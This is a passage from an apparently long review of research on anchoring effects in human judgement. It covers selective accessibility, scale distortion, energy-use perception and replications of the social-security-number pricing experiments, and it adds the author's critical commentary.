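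The second study avoids this problem, because nobody heard a friend's opinion. Thirty-one students estimated the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. They first compared one chance with 20% and the other with 80%, after reading that the numbers were random. Some then listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it would not, and some listed none. The averages below are in standard deviations from the average answer:

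| | No reasons | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% anchor | 0.37 | 0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20% anchor | −0.39 | 0.12 | −0.67 |

Reasons for the event raised estimates after either anchor, and reasons against it lowered them. But among people who had listed the same kind of reasons, those with the high anchor still gave higher estimates, and this gap did not change significantly. So the reasons did not remove the anchor's influence. When people argued against their own anchor, their reasons pushed estimates slightly too far in the other direction, to −0.26 after the 80% anchor and 0.12 after the 20% anchor.

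This result doesn't fit selective accessibility very well. In the river example, the high anchor has already brought all three high facts to mind, so listing reasons for a high answer should change little. Yet reasons that agreed with the anchor moved estimates almost as much as reasons that opposed it. Mussweiler and colleagues suggest that people found further reasons when asked for them. With only 10 or 11 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real difference.

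The remedy can reduce accuracy when the anchor is good. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that people who correct for an influence that isn't there can make an accurate judgement worse. Someone who started from an anchor of 2,000 miles for the length of the Mississippi would make their estimate worse by lowering it.

### Looking for the facts themselves

In all of these experiments, researchers inferred what people were thinking from their estimates or response times. A better test is to check whether an anchor brings matching facts to mind. Bahník and Strack describe an experiment from 2000 that seemed to show that it does. After comparing the price of cars with a high anchor, people were quicker to recognise words associated with luxury cars.

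In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (2019), Harris, Blower and colleagues tried to reproduce a selective accessibility finding from *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000). They ran four experiments with the original kind of test and a fifth with a different method. None of the five showed evidence of selective accessibility.

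Harris and colleagues also concluded that some of these tests have a shaky theoretical basis, and advised against using the original test for this purpose. Even a positive result would have been hard to interpret, because a high price may remind people of luxury cars whether or not they test that price as a possible answer.

Bahník (2021) used a more natural measure in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*. After the comparative question, he asked people to name an example from the same category as the thing they were judging. If selective accessibility is right, someone who has just compared the price of German cars with a high anchor should be more likely to name a Mercedes than a cheaper car. The anchors had no such effect on the examples people gave.

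However, people who named examples with higher values gave higher estimates, which supports the second half of the mechanism, that people judge by whatever comes to mind. The first half failed, and without it the anchor can't influence the estimate through this mechanism. The support for the second half is indirect, since a person who thinks cars are expensive may both name an expensive one and give a high estimate. Naming one example is also a coarse measure, because many people may name the most familiar one whatever the anchor.

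Bahník had worked with Strack on the New York experiment five years earlier, so this negative result did not come from a long-standing opponent of the theory.

### First offers in negotiations

The first offer in a negotiation is an anchor. A high asking price may lead the buyer to think of features that would justify it. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker et al., 2025) combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who made the first offer got better deals than those who went second (g = 0.42), and ambitious first offers led to better deals than moderate ones (g = 1.14).

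Ambitious offers also led to fewer agreements and left the other side less satisfied. The benefits are less certain than these averages suggest, because studies that found them were probably more likely to be published. Estimates of the advantage of going first ranged from −0.13 to 0.32, depending on how they were corrected for this publication bias, and some corrections reduced the benefit of an ambitious offer to about a third of a standard deviation.

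The meta-analysis can't show whether selective accessibility causes the benefits, because only 11 of the 90 studies measured any mechanism. Petrowsky and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 1,052 and 1,069 participants. In the first, participants acted as the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. They received a first offer of $21, $26, $31 or $36 million and replied with up to four counteroffers. The second experiment used the sale of a café, with several issues to settle. In both, higher first offers led to higher counteroffers.

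Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "The first offer made me think of the plant's upsides and benefits." Petrowsky and colleagues conclude in their abstract that selective accessibility drove the effect on counteroffers. In their detailed results, buyers who reported more of these thoughts did make higher counteroffers, but, oddly, a higher first offer led buyers to report fewer of them.

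Researchers estimate how much of an effect runs through a mechanism like this by multiplying how much the offer changes the thoughts by how much the thoughts change the counteroffer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a higher offer lowers the score for thoughts by 0.2 points, and each point raises the counteroffer by $1 million. The route through thoughts then lowers the counteroffer by $200,000. So selective accessibility, as measured here, worked against the effect it was supposed to explain, and other influences must have outweighed it, including that a high offer made the seller seem more powerful.

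Petrowsky and colleagues acknowledge this reversal and suggest that very high offers may have made buyers too angry to dwell on the plant's good points. People may also be poor at reporting which facts influenced them, especially after they have finished negotiating, but that would better explain finding no effect than finding the opposite effect. Unlike an arbitrary number, a first offer also lets the buyer infer what the seller hopes to get, so it could influence the price even if it brought no facts to mind.

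### Is "falsified" the right word?

Röseler and colleagues write that the selective accessibility model "has been falsified", citing studies by Bahník and by Harris and colleagues. That claim is too strong for the theory as a whole. Harris and colleagues doubted that their main test was good, and Bahník's single examples could miss a change in what people remember about the particular thing they are judging. Neither study explains why an anchor for a building's height has so little effect on estimates of its width.

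But the theory's central and distinctive claim, that an anchor brings matching facts to mind, is unsupported, though it has not been falsified. Every attempt described here to observe this since 2019 has failed or, in the negotiations, found the reverse. The results that still agree with the theory, including those for the Brandenburg Gate and New York and the eye movements that Yu and colleagues recorded, have other explanations.

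A fairer test would have people write down everything they think of during the comparison, before they know they will have to give an estimate. Judges who had not seen the anchors could then rate whether each thought suggests a high or a low answer. If the estimates differed between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups but the ratings did not, the claim "falsified" would be much easier to defend.

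## The weight of a giraffe and the power of appliances: how a number changes the use of a scale

An anchor could also change an estimate without changing what people believe. Someone may have a good idea of how big a giraffe is but be unsure how heavy 800 pounds is, so their answer depends partly on how large 800 seems at that moment. According to Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon's 2012 theory of scale distortion, anchors change how large such numbers seem.

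In one experiment, people who had first judged a raccoon's weight in pounds estimated that a giraffe weighs 709 pounds. People with no earlier question estimated 1,254 pounds. A third group, who first rated the raccoon's heaviness on a seven-point scale, estimated 1,265 pounds. So thinking about a light animal lowered the estimate only when people gave that animal's weight in pounds.

Researchers call this sequential anchoring, because the anchor is a person's answer to an earlier question. Nobody asked these people to compare the two animals. They are also unlikely to have started from the raccoon's weight and adjusted, since nobody thinks it is close to a giraffe's.

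### A contrast that lowers the answer

Scale distortion is a contrast effect, like the one in the lifted-weight experiments, but the contrast is between numbers. Next to 20 pounds, 1,000 pounds seems like a lot. The giraffe seems as heavy as it did before, so people choose a smaller number to match it, and their answer is closer to the raccoon's weight.

Suppose a giraffe rates 50 on a person's private scale of heaviness (the numbers here are invented). Normally, each 25 pounds feels like one unit, so the person answers 50 × 25 = 1,250 pounds. After the person considers the raccoon, each 14 pounds feels like one unit, so they answer 50 × 14 = 700 pounds, even though their idea of the giraffe has not changed.

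If this is right, the unit of the first answer should matter. Frederick and Mochon had people judge a blue whale's weight before the giraffe's. Those who judged the whale in pounds gave higher estimates for the giraffe than people with no earlier question. Those who judged it in tons did not, even though they had thought about the same enormous animal.

Frederick and Mochon also reversed the task by asking people to choose an animal that weighs 1,000 pounds. If a small number makes 1,000 pounds feel heavier, people should choose a heavier animal, and they did. The result could also mean that the first question made all animals seem lighter, so people needed a heavier one to reach 1,000 pounds.

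Height estimates help distinguish the two explanations. If people had thought of the giraffe as a smaller animal, they should also have thought it shorter. But judging another animal's weight did not change their estimates of the giraffe's height in feet. This result is harder to explain by selective accessibility, because facts about a small, light giraffe should affect both estimates.

### Batteries and washing machines

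Scale distortion requires a number. In *Anchoring in sequential judgments*, Mochon and Frederick (2013) asked participants whether a camera costs more or less than a stated price or another product. The other product was either batteries, which cost about $6 in shops, or a washing machine, which cost about $900. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016) discuss this experiment at length in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*.

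| The camera compared with | Average estimate of the camera's price |
|---|---|
| $6 | $164 |
| A pack of AA batteries | $158 |
| $900 | $376 |
| A washing machine | $189 |

The two stated prices led to very different estimates, but the difference between the two products was not statistically significant. The $6 anchor had no more effect than the batteries, so the contrast between prices and products comes entirely from the $900 anchor.

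Harris and Speekenbrink suggest a way to reconcile selective accessibility with this result. People who compare a camera with a washing machine look for ways the prices might be equal, and they can think of cheap washing machines as easily as expensive cameras. A stated price of $900 can't change in this way. Harris and Speekenbrink call this explanation speculative, but it would be easy to test by telling people the washing machine's price.

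Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019), in *Variations on anchoring*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They analysed answers from 388 people on 21 scales, including weight, speed and temperature. For weight, people estimated a donkey in kilograms, sometimes after questions about a fox or an elephant. The table shows how far their answers moved, in standard deviations, from the answers of people with no earlier question:

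| Before the estimate, people | Low anchor, such as the fox | High anchor, such as the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated the other object | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Estimated it, then compared the two objects | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Only compared the two objects | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| Imagined both anchors on a scale, then estimated one | −0.04 | 0.01 |

Comparing a donkey with an elephant had no detectable effect by itself, which agrees with the camera experiment. But the effect of a previous estimate was small. The low and high groups in the first row differed by a quarter of a standard deviation, less than a third of the average anchoring effect that Schley and Weingarten found. The shift after the low anchor was not significant.

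The last row shows a test of a remedy based on scale distortion. Bahník and colleagues reasoned that people who had already placed a fox and an elephant on the scale would have fixed points, so a later number could not distort it. The anchor's effect nearly vanished. However, these people had considered an anchor on each side of the donkey, and two opposite anchors might cancel out even if the scale had not changed.

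When people estimated both a low and a high anchor, the second seemed to have slightly more influence. Answers moved by 0.12 when the high anchor came second and by 0.02 when the low one did, but neither shift was statistically significant. Scale distortion would predict this pattern, since the latest number should most affect how large the next one seems. The 2025 experiments on conflicting anchors found the opposite, an advantage for first anchors.

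A simple contrast between numbers also can't explain why the effect depends on what the numbers describe. Mochon and Frederick found that a raccoon's weight influenced estimates of a giraffe's weight, but a tricycle's weight did not. They proposed that people spontaneously compare two things only if they are similar. When the researchers asked people to compare dissimilar things, the effect returned. The theory therefore needs a rule for which numbers people relate to each other, much as selective accessibility needs a rule for which facts apply.

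### From tons to pounds, and from pounds to feet

Harris and Speekenbrink suspected that Frederick and Mochon had found no effect across units because they had not asked people to compare the animals. In their own first experiment, Harris and Speekenbrink analysed answers from 835 people, some of whom estimated an elephant's weight before a giraffe's. Some people in that group also said whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant. People who estimated only the giraffe's weight gave an average of 1,131 pounds.

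| Unit for the elephant | Giraffe, without a comparison | Giraffe, after a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds | 1,488 pounds | 1,593 pounds |
| Tons | 1,065 pounds | 1,588 pounds |

Harris and Speekenbrink got the same result as Frederick and Mochon when they left out the comparison, but the unit made no difference when they included it. The typical answer for the elephant was 3 tons, so if the 3 had simply stayed on people's minds, it should have lowered their estimates for the giraffe.

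This result is compatible with scale distortion. Harris and Speekenbrink acknowledge that people may have converted 3 tons into 6,000 pounds to compare the animals, which would make other numbers of pounds seem small. The effect across units also depends on excluding five people who put the giraffe below 10 pounds, most likely because they were still answering in tons.

People can't convert pounds into feet, so the next two experiments asked for the giraffe's height. In the first of these, one group estimated a wolf's weight, said whether a giraffe weighs more, and then put the giraffe's height at 16.5 feet on average. A group with no earlier questions said 19.8 feet. The other experiment replaced the wolf with a number from a spinning-wheel display, which people compared with the giraffe's weight:

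| Number for the giraffe's weight | Average estimate of its height |
|---|---|
| About 100 pounds | 15.3 feet |
| About 4,000 pounds | 15.7 feet |
| None | 17.1 feet |

Harris and Speekenbrink take the lower estimates after the wolf and after the 100-pound anchor as support for anchoring across dimensions. They admit that the high anchor weakens the case, but I think it does so more than they allow. One anchor was about 40 times the other, yet people gave almost the same height after both. Thinking about a giraffe's weight at all may have lowered the height estimates. The wolf experiment can't rule this out, because it had no high anchor and its control group answered no question about weight.

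The evidence on height and width is also less settled than it appeared from the Brandenburg Gate experiment. According to Harris and Speekenbrink, Frederick and Mochon ran an experiment with more statistical power and found that an anchor influenced estimates of a different dimension when both used the same unit. Scale distortion predicts this result because height and width share the metre scale, but it is harder to reconcile with the larger studies in which changing the dimension reduced or removed anchoring.

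In their last experiment, Harris and Speekenbrink showed people a credit card bill for $1,937.28 and asked how many dollars they would repay. Some saw a minimum payment of $38.74, some saw the same minimum as 2% of the balance, and others saw no minimum. Among those who chose not to repay everything, the median payments were $94, $150 and $200 respectively. The minimum therefore lowered payments even when its unit differed from that of the answer, but by less than when it was in dollars.

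Participants in this experiment didn't have to compare anything. But 2% of a bill is easy to convert to dollars, so they may have had a dollar anchor in mind anyway. Unlike a random number, a minimum payment also gives people information about what the bank will accept.

### Twelve questions later

If an anchor works by making other numbers seem larger or smaller, a new number on the same scale should replace its effect. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) tested this with 512 people in Prague. They first compared 13 lengths, heights and distances, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the lengths of a football field and the longest ship, with random numbers of metres from 1 to 1,000. After all 13 comparisons, they estimated each one in the same order.

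Twelve other questions in metres therefore separated each anchor from its estimate. For the first object, these were all comparisons, and for the last, they were all estimates. Each question introduced another number that could change how large a given number of metres seemed.

The anchors still affected people's estimates, which rose by about 234 metres when the anchor for that object rose from 1 to 1,000. The effect appeared for every object and at every position in the order. People's answer for the previous object had much less influence. When that answer was 1,000 metres higher, the next was about 35 metres higher, and even this may only reflect people's tendency to give similar answers in a row.

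This is strong evidence that anchoring after a comparative question does not depend on a brief distortion of the scale. Scale distortion could still explain the result in two ways. People may have formed an estimate during the comparison, when the scale was distorted, and remembered it. Or they may have remembered the anchor when they saw the object again, and it distorted the scale again. Bahník considers both, but both rely on memory to explain an effect that the theory originally attributed to a passing change in how numbers feel.

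The giraffe experiments and the Prague experiment may have produced different effects. Selective accessibility can't easily explain why estimating a raccoon's weight influences estimates of a giraffe's, while an effect that lasts through 12 other numbers is hard to explain by scale distortion. Bahník himself says that scale distortion fits sequential anchoring well. On present evidence, I would use it to explain only that small effect, not the large one that follows a comparative question.

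### Lines instead of numbers

Anchors can influence physical judgements even without numbers. In *The long and short of it*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2006) had people reproduce a length, weight or loudness they had just encountered. Some adjusted upwards from a small physical anchor and others downwards from a large one. Those who adjusted upwards stopped lower than those who adjusted downwards.

This pattern fits insufficient adjustment better than scale distortion, because people visibly started at the anchor and moved away from it, and they had no numerical scale to distort. LeBoeuf and Shafir found that people who received no anchor also produced low values, and suggested that they had increased the length or loudness from a low starting point of their own. So a group without an anchor is not always a neutral comparison.

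Memory can add a second bias, because people tend to reproduce lines as closer to the average length than they were. In *Relative influence of anchoring and centering biases in reconstructive memory*, Duffy, Crawford and Smith had 120 people reproduce 90 lines by adjusting a line on a screen. The researchers eliminated this tendency by choosing a starting line that biased people in the opposite direction. Judgements can therefore be accurate on average because two biases cancel out.

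Even the length of a line people have just drawn can influence their numerical estimates. In *Anchors aweigh*, Oppenheimer, LeBoeuf and Brewer (2008) asked students to copy either one-inch or 3.5-inch lines, then to estimate the length of the Mississippi in an apparently unrelated task. Those who had drawn the longer lines estimated 1,224 miles on average, 504 miles more than the others. In a second experiment, people recruited on the streets of San Francisco estimated Honolulu's average July temperature at 87.5°F after drawing long lines and 84.0°F after drawing short ones.

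An inch-long line is not a possible answer to either question, and it is hard to see which facts about Honolulu it could bring to mind. Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed that drawing a long line brings to mind largeness in general, which raises the next answer, an effect they call magnitude priming.

A third experiment tested whether people respond to a line's actual length or to how long it looks in its surroundings. Students copied the course of the Mississippi at a small or a large size. Some saw only the line, and others saw it on a map of the United States scaled to match.

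| Setting | Estimate after the short line | Estimate after the long line |
|---|---|---|
| Line alone | 900 miles | 1,368 miles |
| Line on a map | 1,541 miles | 1,456 miles |

When the line was on a map, its length no longer mattered. Oppenheimer and colleagues conclude that a line works as an anchor only if it looks long or short next to what surrounds it. But the map also showed students that the river crosses much of the country. People who can see this have less need of any other cue, which might be why the line lost its influence.

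Magnitude priming does not easily explain the giraffe estimates. Rating a raccoon's heaviness on a seven-point scale made people think about something light, and estimating an elephant's weight in tons made them think about something huge, but without a comparison, neither task changed their estimates of the giraffe's weight in pounds. Drawing the lines may matter, since later researchers could not produce the effect when people only looked at them. The differences in the first two experiments were also only just significant, so they need large replications before they can be strong evidence against scale distortion.

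### Recessions and donations

If an anchor changes only how people use a unit, it should not change what they do. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, set out to use anchors as a tool for changing beliefs and measuring the consequences. They randomly give people a high or low anchor, ask for an estimate, and then ask about a decision that might depend on it. In its simplest form, they calculate:

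effect of the belief = difference between the groups in the decision ÷ difference between the groups in the belief

People who believe that others give a lot to charity may also be richer or kinder, so researchers use a random anchor, which is unrelated to wealth or kindness. The calculation works only if the anchor affects the decision solely through the belief.

In one experiment, about 1,000 Israelis said whether the average household donates more or less than a given amount, either 120 or 12,000 shekels a year. They then estimated the average donation and said how much they would donate themselves if they won 100,000 shekels. The high anchor made estimates of the average about 5.5 times as large as the low anchor did. By the formula, a tenfold increase in that estimate made people's own intended donation 1.9 times as large. When the experiment was repeated with new participants, the figure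 was about 1.6.

Scale distortion could also explain what looks like a change in belief with a real consequence, because people gave both answers in shekels. If considering 12,000 shekels makes smaller sums seem trivial, people will name larger sums for the average household and for themselves, even if their beliefs about other people's generosity haven't changed. The condition that the calculation depends on would then not hold.

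The experiments on recession separate the two explanations better, because they included questions without numbers. In the second round, people considered a 10% or an 80% chance of a recession, and the high anchor raised their own estimates by 16 percentage points. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues then measured expectations about unemployment and household finances:

| Question | Form of the answer | Effect of believing a recession more likely |
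|---|---|---|
| National unemployment | Percentage | Higher, by 0.54 points for each extra point |
| Own unemployment | Percentage | Higher, by 0.23 points for each extra point |
| National unemployment | Words, from strong increase to strong decrease | None detected |
| Household finances | Words, from much worse off to much better off | None detected |

People who considered 80% gave higher percentages on later questions but did not describe the future as worse in words, as scale distortion predicts. The estimated effects on the verbal answers were precise enough to rule out effects as large as the ordinary correlations between these beliefs and expectations, so imprecision does not fully explain the difference.

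Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their results contradict scale distortion, for two reasons. First, the anchors still had some effect an average of 8.8 days later, when 895 participants answered again without seeing them. The difference in the estimated chance of a recession had shrunk from 16 points to about 5. A momentary change in how percentages feel can't easily explain an effect that lasts this long, although some people may have remembered their first answers.

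Their other reason is that anchors did not affect unrelated beliefs. For example, a recession anchor did not change later estimates of how well a vaccine works. But that test used the first round's anchors of 5% and 40%, which had moved beliefs about the recession by only 3.5 points, and another task came between the two questions. A small or short-lived distortion would have been easy to miss.

A further round used 51 anchors from 0% to 100%. The average estimate stayed at about 43% for every anchor up to 40%, then rose most steeply for anchors between 40% and 55%. A fixed weighted average would have produced a steady rise from the lowest anchor to the highest. The flat stretch is also hard to explain by scale distortion, because an anchor of 5% should make a given percentage seem larger than an anchor of 40% does.

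### How much power does a clothes dryer use?

Researchers who study public beliefs often have to ask for numbers in unfamiliar units. In *Public perceptions of energy consumption and savings*, Attari, Dekay and Davidson (2010) asked 505 people how much energy various devices and activities use or save. They recruited participants through Craigslist advertisements in seven American cities (Attari, 2011, *Human behavior and energy consumption*). They told participants that a 100-watt light bulb uses 100 units of energy in an hour, and asked them to give their answers in the same units.

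People underestimated the energy use and savings of 15 activities by a factor of 2.8 on average. They slightly overestimated the energy used by devices that need little and greatly underestimated the energy used by those that need a lot. Attari and colleagues concluded that the public has serious misperceptions about energy.

Frederick, Mochon and Andrew Meyer objected in a 2011 letter. When they changed the reference device and the unit, people's estimates changed too. The factor of 2.8 may therefore reflect the use of a light bulb as the reference in the question, as well as people's beliefs about appliances.

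A calculation shows how much the reference could matter. Suppose people know which appliances use more energy but make all the differences too small, and that they keep the reference device at its stated value:

estimate = reference × (true value ÷ reference)^0.31

With an exponent of 1, every estimate would be correct. With 0.31, which is close to what later researchers measured, people treat a tenfold difference as roughly a twofold one. The formula then gives these estimates, in watt-hours:

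| Device | True use in an hour | Estimate when the reference is a 100-watt bulb | Estimate when the reference is a clothes dryer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charger | 5 | 40 | 500 |
| Bulb | 100 | 100 | 1,270 |
| Clothes dryer | 4,000 | 310 | 4,000 |

People seem to underestimate the dryer by a factor of 13 when the bulb is the reference, and to overestimate the bulb by the same factor when the dryer is the reference, even though their understanding of the devices is the same in both columns. The formula is a simplification, since a new reference might also change the exponent, but it shows that an average error can reverse without any change in belief.

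Attari, DeKay and colleagues (2011) responded in the same journal with *Reply to Frederick et al*, under the heading "Anchoring effects on energy perceptions". The original survey also had evidence that depends less on the bulb, because Attari and colleagues had asked people to rank activities as well as give estimates in units, and a ranking has no units to distort. They again found that people did not distinguish enough between large and small uses of energy.

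People also described in their own words the most effective thing they could do to save energy. Most mentioned using things less, such as turning off lights or driving less, whereas experts recommend more efficient equipment. The choice of reference device cannot explain this difference, though it may partly reflect which actions people find easiest or cheapest.

A more familiar unit might help people. Most people describe the energy they use to heat their homes in terms of money, according to *Consumers’ perceptions of energy use and energy savings*, a review of earlier research. The review concludes that the studies are too small and too varied to show whether people judge electricity use better in money or in energy units.

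### Teaching people the scale

Shahzeen Attari and two colleagues later ran an experiment that separated what people know about appliances from how they use the scale. In 2018, they asked 1,645 people online to estimate how much electricity 36 appliances use in an hour. They told everyone that a 100-watt bulb uses 100 units. They also gave some people two figures near the ends of the scale, 5 units for a phone charger and about 4,000 for a clothes dryer. They told others the rule that large appliances which mainly heat or cool use much more energy than people think. A third group got both the figures and the rule.

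The researchers plotted each person's estimates against the true values on logarithmic scales, on which equal steps stand for equal ratios. They then divided the slope of the line into two parts:

slope = correlation × (spread of estimates ÷ spread of true values)

A slope of 1 means that estimates grow in proportion to real energy use. The correlation measures how well a person's estimates follow the real differences between appliances. The ratio of spreads measures how much of the scale the person uses. Someone who put the appliances in a sensible order but kept every answer between 50 and 500 would have a high correlation and a low ratio.

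| Help | Slope | Correlation | Ratio of spreads | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the bulb | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 60% |
| Two figures | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 60% |
| Rule about heating and cooling | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 62% |

The two figures mainly helped people use more of the scale. They barely improved the correlation, so people still mixed up which appliances use more energy. The rule affected the slope less but the correlation more. With both the figures and the rule, the slope rose to 0.48, which means people treated a tenfold difference as a threefold one.

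Attari and her colleagues also tried adding a figure only at the high end. Estimates rose overall, and people still overestimated appliances that use little energy. This supports the objection that the size of the average error depends on the reference, so the factor of 2.8 can't be treated as a fixed measure of what people believe.

People's estimates differed too little between large and small users of energy. Learning two well-chosen figures raised the slope from 0.31 to 0.44, so a good deal of the original flatness came from how people used the scale, but much of it remained. The correlation hardly changed, so people were still almost as confused about which appliances use more energy.

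The last column of the table comes from a separate task, in which people chose which of two actions would save more energy, such as drying clothes on a line or reading a book instead of watching 20 hours of television. The rule added only about two correct choices per hundred, and the two figures had no detectable effect. We would expect this if the figures changed only people's use of watt-hours, but the difference between the effects of the two kinds of help was not statistically significant (p = 0.096).

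People's reported habits showed the same division. Those whose estimates correlated more strongly with the true values were more likely to own efficient light bulbs and refrigerators, and reported slightly shorter showers. Those who used more of the scale were no more likely to own either, and reported longer showers. Attari and her colleagues suggest that these people may simply give more extreme numbers to any question, including how many minutes they shower.

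## Social security numbers and prices: whether a random number is enough

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported that a random number had a large influence on the price people would pay for goods such as a box of chocolates. The influence should have been small, because people use dollars far more often than watt-hours and need no outside facts to decide what the chocolates are worth to them.

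Fifty-five MBA students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) saw six products without being told the shop prices, which averaged about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number, an identity number issued by the US government, into a price, so a number ending in 25 became $25. For each product, they said whether they would buy it at that price, then stated the most they would pay.

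### A rule that makes honesty pay

The students knew they might have to buy something. Chance decided whether a purchase would depend on their yes-or-no answer or on their stated maximum. If it was the maximum, the experimenters used a rule from the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. They drew a price at random, and if it was below the student's maximum, the student bought the product at that price.

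Suppose a keyboard is worth $40 to a student:

| Stated maximum | If the random price is $30 | If the random price is $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | Does not buy, and misses a gain of $10 | Does not buy |
| $40 | Buys, and gains $10 | Does not buy |
| $60 | Buys, and gains $10 | Buys, and loses $10 |

The student does best to state the true value, $40, because a lower figure could only lose a bargain and a higher one could only lead to a bad purchase. When selling, people instead state the lowest price they would accept, and sell at the random price if it is higher.

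The rule works only if people understand it. Prelec had explained it in class before the experiment. In a later replication that used lotteries, a few people asked for more than the largest prize they could win.

### Arbitrary levels, sensible differences

The table compares the fifth of students with the lowest two-digit numbers and the fifth with the highest, and gives the correlation between number and stated maximum across all 55:

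| Product | Average maximum, lowest fifth | Average maximum, highest fifth | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 0.42 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 0.52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 0.33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 0.33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 0.32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 0.42 |

All six correlations were statistically significant, but each fifth contained only about 11 students, and the highest fifth accounts for much of the effect. For the average wine, the three middle fifths offered between $12.55 and $15.45, with no steady rise from one fifth to the next.

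The students disagreed widely about how much the products were worth, but over 95% offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this "coherent arbitrariness". The general level of a person's prices is arbitrary, because an irrelevant number can move it, but the differences between the prices make sense.

They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact value. Suppose a student whose number is 25 would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. The student could answer yes or no to "Would you pay $25 for the average wine?" But a student who says yes has to value the rare wine at more than $25 to be consistent. The first decision is close to arbitrary, and the later ones follow from it.

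Ariely and colleagues next used an experience that people could sample in full, since a student might not know how much they would enjoy a bottle of wine. They played 132 people at MIT a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, three times each. Those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.5. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and the gap between them did not close over the nine rounds.

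An auction did not remove the effect either. People in groups of six to eight bid against each other to be paid to hear the noise, after considering a payment of either 10 cents or a dollar. Bids converged within each group, but everyone in a group had seen the same anchor, so the low-anchor and high-anchor groups settled at different levels. The average payment for a sound was 8 cents in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor groups.

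Economists often infer what people value from how they respond to price changes. Coherent arbitrariness is a problem for this method because people can respond sensibly to every change even when their initial valuation was largely arbitrary.

The anchors may have changed only the prices. In a version with 90 students and anchors from their social security numbers, students with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average to listen to the noise, and those with low numbers asked for $3.55. Yet the anchor made no difference when they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus. Scale distortion would predict this, since the ranking didn't use dollars. But a further experiment found an effect without money. People who had first considered one minute of noise as an alternative to an unpleasant drink would then put up with 82 seconds of it to avoid drinking, compared with 162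 seconds for those who had considered three minutes. Time is also a numerical scale, so this result doesn't rule out scale distortion.

### Replications that disagree

Bergman and colleagues (2010) repeated the product experiment with 116 students in Sweden, again using identity numbers. They found a significant effect for five of six products, according to *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019).

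Two years later, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis reported almost no anchoring effect in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*. (WTP is willingness to pay, the price people state as buyers, and WTA is willingness to accept, the price they state as sellers.) A computer gave students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a number from 0 to 99. When 79 of them stated selling prices for six products, the correlations with the number ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was significant. When another 78 stated buying prices, all the correlations were close to zero.

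Samples this small give imprecise correlations. With 78 people, a correlation of −0.04 is compatible with a true value from about −0.26 to 0.18. That range excludes every correlation in the original table, but the original estimates are about as imprecise. With 55 people, 0.33 is compatible with a true value from 0.07 to 0.55. The true effect could be modest, with one study overestimating it and the other failing to detect it.

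Fudenberg and colleagues thought their explanation of the payment rule might have weakened the anchoring effect, so they ran the selling experiment again without it. The effect was still very weak. They also asked 108 people for selling prices for simple lotteries, such as an even chance of winning $100 or nothing, and found no correlation above 0.08 between people's numbers and their prices. They concluded that anchoring is real but small, partly because people with the highest numbers asked at least slightly more than people with the lowest for all six products in the first experiment.

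In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) tested 316 people in Amsterdam and made it as obvious as they could that the number was random. An experimenter brought a ten-sided die to each person's cubicle, and the person rolled it twice to set a price, so a six and then a four meant €6.40. Participants said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then stated the lowest price they would accept. Those with above-median anchors asked for €6.07 on average and the others for €5.79, a difference that was not significant. Each extra euro in the anchor raised the stated price by about 2 cents (95% confidence interval −10 to 14 cents).

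Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause of the disagreement by varying the procedure within a single experiment. They recruited 116 students either in class or by email, and took each student's anchor either from their social security number or from a card drawn from a deck of 100. Each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average buying price by 19 cents. The effect was slightly smaller with social security numbers than with cards, but not significantly so. Recruiting by email made no significant difference either.

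| Study | Source of the number | Task | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | Identity number | Buying | 55 | Correlations from 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Bergman and colleagues | Identity number | Buying | 116 | Significant for five of six products |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Computer | Selling | 79 | Correlations from −0.11 to 0.21 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Computer | Buying | 78 | Correlations close to zero |
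| Yoon and colleagues | Identity number or card | Buying | 116 | Correlations from 0.12 to 0.41 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Die | Selling | 316 | No detectable effect |

The evidence is mixed on whether anchoring affects buyers more than sellers. The effect seems stronger for buyers in the table, but the buyers in Los Angeles showed no effect and the sellers in the original study's noise experiment showed a strong one. Studies that compared buyers and sellers directly also disagree. Simonson and Drolet (2004) found a moderate effect on buying prices and none on selling prices, whereas Sugden and colleagues (2013) found a stronger effect on selling prices.

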